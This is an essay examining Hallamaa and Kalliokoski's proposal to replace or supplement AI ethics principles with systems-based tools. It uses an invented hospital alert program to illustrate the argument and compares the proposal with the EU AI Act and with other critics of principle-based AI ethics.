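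An ethics committee first goes through a list of principles and finds that nurses still make the decisions, the program shows the readings behind each alert, and it uses only data that the hospital already holds. Under "fairness", the committee finds that the program flags 35 of the 40 patients with light skin but only 5 of the 10 with dark skin, because its oxygen sensors work less well on dark skin. After the supplier adjusts the program, it flags 32 of the 40 and 8 of the 10, and the committee approves it.

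After the launch, nurses reach only 27 patients in time, three fewer than before. The managers had shortened the rounds because they expected the program to monitor patients. Nurses now receive 200 alerts a month, four out of five of them false, and answer 60% in time. They therefore reach 24 of the 40 patients whom the program correctly flags. On the shorter rounds, they notice 3 of the 26 patients it misses.

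The four tools would help the hospital in different ways:

- Systems theory directs attention to the alerts, the rounds and the staffing together. The program works as well as it did in the tests, and the loss comes from the combination. Equifunctionality also suggests a comparison with longer rounds and no program.
- A safety researcher asks why it made sense for nurses to ignore alerts. They answer 80% by day but only 40% at night, when fewer nurses are on duty. The hospital could restore the rounds and forward unanswered alerts to a doctor.
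- Impact management brings the side effects to light. Nurses answer 96 false alerts a month, and at ten minutes each this takes 16 hours away from other patients.
- With a theory of change, the hospital would have written down before the launch that nurses must answer nearly every alert. It could have tested this on one ward for a week.

But these tools could easily miss what the committee found. The program flags 40 patients both before and after the supplier's adjustment, so a hospital that counts only the total sees no difference. Impact management includes the question of who is affected, but someone must already think that skin colour matters to divide the patients by it. The committee didn't ask about the rounds, but it might have if it had used the European guidelines' assessment list, which includes a question about relying too much on a system.

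### What counts as success

Resilience is good only if the system's main task is acceptable. A smuggling network that finds a new route within hours of a border closure is highly resilient. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski recognise this when they call resilience a morally acceptable goal provided the task is ethically sound and performing it violates no moral norms. None of their four tools can establish whether a task meets that condition. The tools need a normative premise from somewhere else, which is the objection they report against casuistry.

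Impact management has the same difficulty, because someone must decide which impacts count and how to weigh them. The version Hallamaa and Kalliokoski describe takes its aims from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a list of general aims that governments agreed on and handed down to practitioners, much like the guidelines the article criticises. A theory of change likewise starts from a goal somebody has already chosen. The tools are useful once people know roughly what they want, so they can supplement a list of principles but can't replace it.

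Hallamaa and Kalliokoski come closer to this view in a later Finnish article on responsibility when socio-technical systems fail, *Vastuun kantaminen sosioteknisen järjestelmän epäonnistumisessa* (2023). They state that successful action need not be morally good, or good for the people it affects. For example, people judge a weapon's success by the damage it does to its target.

In the 2023 article, Hallamaa and Kalliokoski also discuss how to assign responsibility, which the systems approach makes harder because it allows that a failure can emerge without anyone making a serious mistake. Safety research leaves this question open, since accident investigators deliberately set blame aside so that it doesn't distort their account of the facts. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski treat responsibility as a three-part relation in which someone is responsible to somebody for something. They also argue that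 people can share responsibility by taking part in an outcome, even if they did not physically cause it. In one of their examples, a passenger suggests that a driver show how fast her electric car accelerates, and the police stop them for speeding. The passenger shares responsibility because they shared the driver's intention, even though they never touched the controls.

On this view, the hospital's managers would share responsibility for the patients the nurses missed, because the managers shortened the rounds. This useful answer comes from the philosophy of action, so it is hard to reconcile with the hope at the end of the 2022 article that AI ethics might become less philosophical.

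### Who pays for neglect?

The idea that decency pays depends on Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's claim that neglecting safety will "before long" cost more than investing in it, but they give no figures. Their best evidence is in Hallamaa, Haikarainen and Kalliokoski's earlier Finnish article on AI and safety, *Tekoälyteknologiat ja turvallisuus* (2021), which discusses the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a sensor fault disrupted the flight control system. Boeing had not told pilots about changes to that system, partly to spare airlines the cost of extra training. Authorities then grounded nearly 400 aircraft for more than 20 months. Hallamaa and colleagues conclude that business models that bypass safety produce losses.

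Boeing lost money largely because authorities grounded its aircraft. A plane crash is also hard to hide, and investigators can usually trace its causes. US congressional investigators found that official oversight had been too weak before the crashes, so the prospect of losses had not been enough to make the company careful. In this case, acting decently would have saved Boeing money mainly because there were rules and people to enforce them.

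The claim can fail completely when other people bear the harm. In the Dutch benefits scandal, families went into debt and some lost their homes, while the officials who relied on the risk scores suffered neither harm. The invented hospital might even save money by shortening its rounds, and the relatives of a patient who died might never learn that an alert had gone unanswered. A developer who asks only whether safety is in their own interest would have little reason to prevent such harms.

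### The EU AI Act

Legislators can make companies bear more of the costs they cause, and the EU's AI Act is an attempt to regulate the risks of AI. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski complained that the 2021 draft was not systemic. In their view, it concentrated on high-risk systems and reduced those systems' risks "in a deductive manner", by reference to legal and ethical principles such as those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

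The complaint was only partly fair. The draft did sort systems into categories and attach duties to each, but it also included two ideas that safety researchers would recognise. It required providers of high-risk systems to manage risks continuously throughout the system's life, and to use data from its operation after sale.

The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 keeps these duties and adds a form of impact assessment. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some private organisations must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow and what they would do about it. The Act is still less systemic than Hallamaa and Kalliokoski would like. Providers must manage only the risks they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so the supplier of the hospital program would not have to deal with a later decision to shorten the rounds. The Act does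 require organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and to assign competent people to oversee them.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until, at the latest, December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

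## How the article was received and where it stands in the debate on principles

### Citations and readers

In February 2026, the publisher's page for *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics* listed 42 citations and 21,213 views. The paper has received little public discussion. By October 2024, Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research outside academic journals, had found mentions of it by two X users and on one Wikipedia page. Seventy people had saved it in Mendeley, a program for managing references. Altmetric still ranked it above about two thirds of publications of the same age, presumably because most papers get no public attention.

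The XR Guild, an association for people who work on virtual and augmented reality, also lists *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics* in its library and repeats the article's main claim. The keywords in the listing include bias, privacy and explainability, which the article hardly discusses.

In *AI Ethics and Social Norms*, Veisi, Englert and colleagues (2025) surveyed 111 people and interviewed 38 experts about the ethics of ChatGPT. They cite Hallamaa and Kalliokoski, along with one other source, for the statement that people already use AI to make ethical decisions, which is not the subject of "AI Ethics as Applied Ethics". They come much closer to its subject later, when they observe that practical checklists are often only more detailed versions of the codes they were meant to put into practice, but for this they cite Hagendorff.

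There is no known extended critique of the article, and no known attempt by other researchers to use its four tools together on an AI project. Either may exist among the 42 citations.

### The editorial's reading

The special issue's editorial, *Governance AI ethics*, comments directly on the argument in only two sentences. The editors write that Hallamaa and Kalliokoski want to embed AI ethics in applied ethics by drawing on fields such as safety research and impact assessment, in order to "solidify theory within actionable contexts". They do not mention systems theory, the theory of change or the article's criticism of deduction. Without that criticism, the article looks like a plan for making ethical theory more practical.

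The editors' description better fits another Finnish paper, *AI Ethics* (2021), in which Salo-Pöntinen does argue for grounding AI ethics in applied ethics and the philosophy of technology. That paper appeared in the same conference volume as Hallamaa's paper on safety research.

The editorial is also not an independent judgement of the article. *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics* lists Rousi, the editorial's main author, as its handling editor, and Cañas, one of its two reviewers, wrote another article in the issue.

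### Supplement or replacement?

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's complaint about principles was already common in 2022. According to Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, publication of AI guidelines peaked around 2018, and researchers and regulators then quickly lost interest. Many AI ethicists now agree that the focus on high-level principles was at best insufficient. Luke Munn goes further and calls the principles useless. Mussgnug, citing Ryan Calo, adds that companies' vague promises may even have delayed better regulation. The European guidelines are a partial counterexample, since the AI Act followed them.

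Practitioners have not abandoned principles to the same extent. Cheong, Gao and colleagues observe in *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) that software engineers still approach most ethical concerns about AI agents through principles. They reviewed 33 philosophy papers on such agents, partly to offer engineers an alternative.

It is unclear how far Hallamaa and Kalliokoski would move AI ethics away from principles. Midway through *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics*, they ask what could "complement the deductive and principlistic approach", and they describe their tools as enriching the resources of AI ethics. By the last page, they want AI ethics to focus on its effects in the world "instead of concentrating on lists of principles". The first position is moderate enough that most of the authors discussed below would accept it, while the second is close to Munn's. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski don't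 remark on the difference, but their argument supports only the first, because their tools depend on someone supplying an acceptable goal.

Other writers think that guidelines need more theory. Mussgnug describes a proposal by Westerstrand to base them on Rawls's theory of justice. This would answer an old objection to the four principles of bioethics that Heuser and colleagues trace to Clouser and Gert, namely that principles are only names for things to consider unless a theory connects them. But a better-founded list would still be handed down to engineers, and it would depend on the public accepting Rawls's theory. Bioethicists had the same problem with public acceptance when they first tried to rely on a single moral theory.

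### What principles leave out

Rességuier and Rodrigues argue in *Ethics as attention to context* that principles have value but are too abstract to deal with deep social and political problems. They want to complement principles with attention to context and to relations between people. They advise AI ethicists to work with social scientists on the effects of AI, and with engineers to learn how they build systems and process data. Their position is close to that of Hallamaa and Kalliokoski, who cite an earlier paper by Rességuier and Rodrigues to support their own doubts about applying theory.

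The two pairs disagree about philosophy. Rességuier and Rodrigues want ethicists to draw on more moral theories, including virtue ethics and the ethics of care, which starts from people's dependence on one another. They also warn of a "privilege hazard", the risk that people in privileged positions will fail to notice the injustices a technology perpetuates. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's tools offer little protection against this. In the invented hospital, a more diverse team, as Rességuier and Rodrigues recommend, might have suspected the oxygen sensors sooner, but diversity alone would not have given the team any authority over the product.

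Heuser and colleagues also keep principles and add to them. They point out that theorists and casuists in bioethics agreed that sound judgement about a case needs a further element, either a human faculty or a procedure. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski mostly offer procedures, while Heuser and colleagues offer a faculty, ethical judgement sensitive to "life forms". Life forms, in their sense, are the inherited practices through which people raise children, fall ill, care for one another, grow old and die. These practices carry norms that nobody has fully written down and that people usually notice only when something disturbs them.

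Suppose a care home buys a robot that helps residents to eat. It asks for consent, never hurts anyone and serves all residents equally well, so an assessor checking it against a list of principles finds nothing wrong. But for one resident, lunch with a nurse was the only long conversation of the day. An impact manager who measured nutrition and staff time would also miss this loss. Someone who understood what meals mean to people would probably notice it immediately.

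This is an advantage over the four tools, but a hospital can check whether nurses answered 60% of alerts much more easily than whether a designer showed good judgement about mealtimes. Two sensitive people may also disagree. However, Heuser and colleagues rely on more than individual judgement. They stress that institutions and health policy may matter more than the choices of single decision-makers, and that guidelines often leave unclear which of these they address. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski similarly criticise guidelines that mainly address the individual designer.

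### Does AI need principles of its own?

Mussgnug questions an assumption that Hallamaa and Kalliokoski share with the guidelines, that AI is a distinct field that needs its own ethics. Most AI systems enter a setting that already has norms, such as a clinic, a newsroom or an aid agency. People developed those norms over decades, often after serious failures. Mussgnug borrows the idea of "contextual integrity" from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who used it to explain privacy. A patient who tells her therapist about her depression doesn't expect an advertiser to learn of it, and a system that passes the information on violates the norms of therapy even if the information was never strictly secret.

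Mussgnug extends this from privacy to professional standards in general. For example, some researchers use machine learning to estimate poverty from satellite images and mobile phone data. Specialists in measuring poverty have learned to justify their choice of measure and to test whether it captures what they mean by poverty. Machine learning researchers commonly skip these steps, so aid may go to the wrong places. The existing standards of poverty measurement already cover this mistake, so researchers can recognize it without a new principle of AI ethics.

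Mussgnug thinks talk of a new ethics for AI can make such neglect worse, because it shifts attention from learning existing norms to inventing new ones. It also lets developers treat existing norms as optional until somebody has translated them into "AI ethics". Mussgnug quotes Donald Gotterbarn's 1991 remark that if using a computer is enough to make something a matter of computer ethics, then robbing someone with a scalpel is a matter of medical ethics.

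Hallamaa and Kalliokoski start from nearly the same facts but conclude that AI ethics needs new methods. They note that people use AI for almost any activity, and that AI ethics, unlike medical ethics, has no established profession, institutions or roles behind it. If Mussgnug is right, they overlooked institutions such as hospitals and schools, which are established even if AI development has no institutions of its own. The managers who shortened the nurses' rounds in the invented hospital were changing an established nursing practice, and they would have owed the nurses a justification whether or not a computer program was the reason.

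Hallamaa and Kalliokoski wanted the draft of the EU's AI Act to be more systemic, while Mussgnug worries that the adopted Act is too general because it sets new rules across sectors whose norms differ.

Mussgnug's position works best where existing norms are good and clearly apply. Mussgnug grants that established norms can be harmful, and asks only that people give reasons for departing from them. The position is harder to apply to systems that belong to no single setting. Mussgnug assumed that the vast majority of AI work concerned systems built for one task, but general-purpose agents have since weakened that assumption. Someone may ask the same chatbot about a debt, a rash and a divorce, and the norms of banking, medicine and law differ on what it should do with the answers.

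### Principles as a constitution

Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, defends principles by narrowing what they are for. The name "AI ethics" covers three activities, which Ratti distinguishes by small words:

- Ethics *and* AI: ethicists compare a system's tasks and goals with norms that exist independently of it. They might ask whether a program that processes mortgage applications excludes people unlawfully.
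- Ethics *in* AI: designers build a norm into the system, for instance by choosing a statistical measure of fairness and adjusting the program to meet it.
- Ethics *of* AI: researchers study how a system and the practices around it shape each other, as when a diagnostic program changes the relationship between doctor and patient.

Critics often blame people doing one of these activities for failing at another. Work with principles belongs mainly to ethics *and* AI, which aims to show that a system conflicts with something society values. Turning that finding into a technical design takes other skills. Ratti compares principles to a constitution, which communities must turn into their own standards.

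If the comparison with a constitution holds, it weakens the first step of Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's argument. A constitution may guarantee a fair trial without telling a judge how long to hear each witness. It would make little sense to test a constitution by giving police officers a copy and then a questionnaire, but the experiment on the ACM code worked roughly that way. Weak results from such a test would show only that the detailed standards were missing.

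Hallamaa and Kalliokoski have a good reply, because many guidelines are meant to do more than a constitution does. A document that comes with checklists or technical standards can fairly be judged by whether it helps its intended users. Ratti's charge of misplaced criticism therefore has less force against Hallamaa and Kalliokoski, who deal with practical documents, than against someone who faults the principle of justice for containing no code.

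But Ratti's comparison with constitutions also makes the deductive model seem less important. Constitutions work because legislatures fill in the details and courts settle disputes. AI development has few bodies with comparable authority, so the comparison supports Mittelstadt's point about institutions. A community could interpret its principles carefully and still have nobody with the power to stop a harmful product.

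Ratti's argument does support Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's analogy to bioethics. Ratti agrees with Mittelstadt that AI development doesn't resemble medicine as a profession. But Beauchamp and Childress regard their principles as part of a common morality that binds everyone, and developing AI is human conduct like any other. If the same principles govern both fields, bioethicists' experience of specifying and balancing them should be useful in AI too.

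Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's own proposals fit best under ethics *of* AI. Ratti's main example of this kind of ethics is a program that American health organisations used to find patients who needed extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. The program estimated health risks from past spending on care, and people with poor access to care spend little however ill they are. Nobody could have found the fault by examining the program alone, which is what Hallamaa and Kalliokoski would expect of a socio-technical system.

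Ratti analyses the case with the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge social arrangements by what people are really free to do and be. A bicycle gives people more freedom in the Netherlands, with its cycle paths, than in the Amazon forest. Similarly, a health program benefits people only if they have things like insurance and a nearby clinic, so an assessor should ask who lacks them. The capability approach gives the study of systems a standard of success, which Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's tools lack. However, the approach comes from moral and political philosophy, and Ratti applied it to a fault that other researchers had already found.

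### Guidelines addressed to the model

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski wrote about guidelines for people and do not extend their argument to guidelines for AI models. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values in October 2026, describes how it wants its models to behave. The document resembles the older guidelines in form, but evidence about engineers who read a code does not apply directly to models. A company can train a model on a document and test its behaviour thousands of times, which is impossible with an engineer. Whether this works better is a separate empirical question. The problem of method remains, because a model also has to decide what to do when values conflict or a situation is unclear. Cheong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that, in adding a feature, determines how long the software keeps personal data. If a developer approves the change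 without noticing, perhaps nobody has made that choice deliberately. They advise teams to decide in advance which choices an agent must refer to a human, and to combine written instructions with checks.
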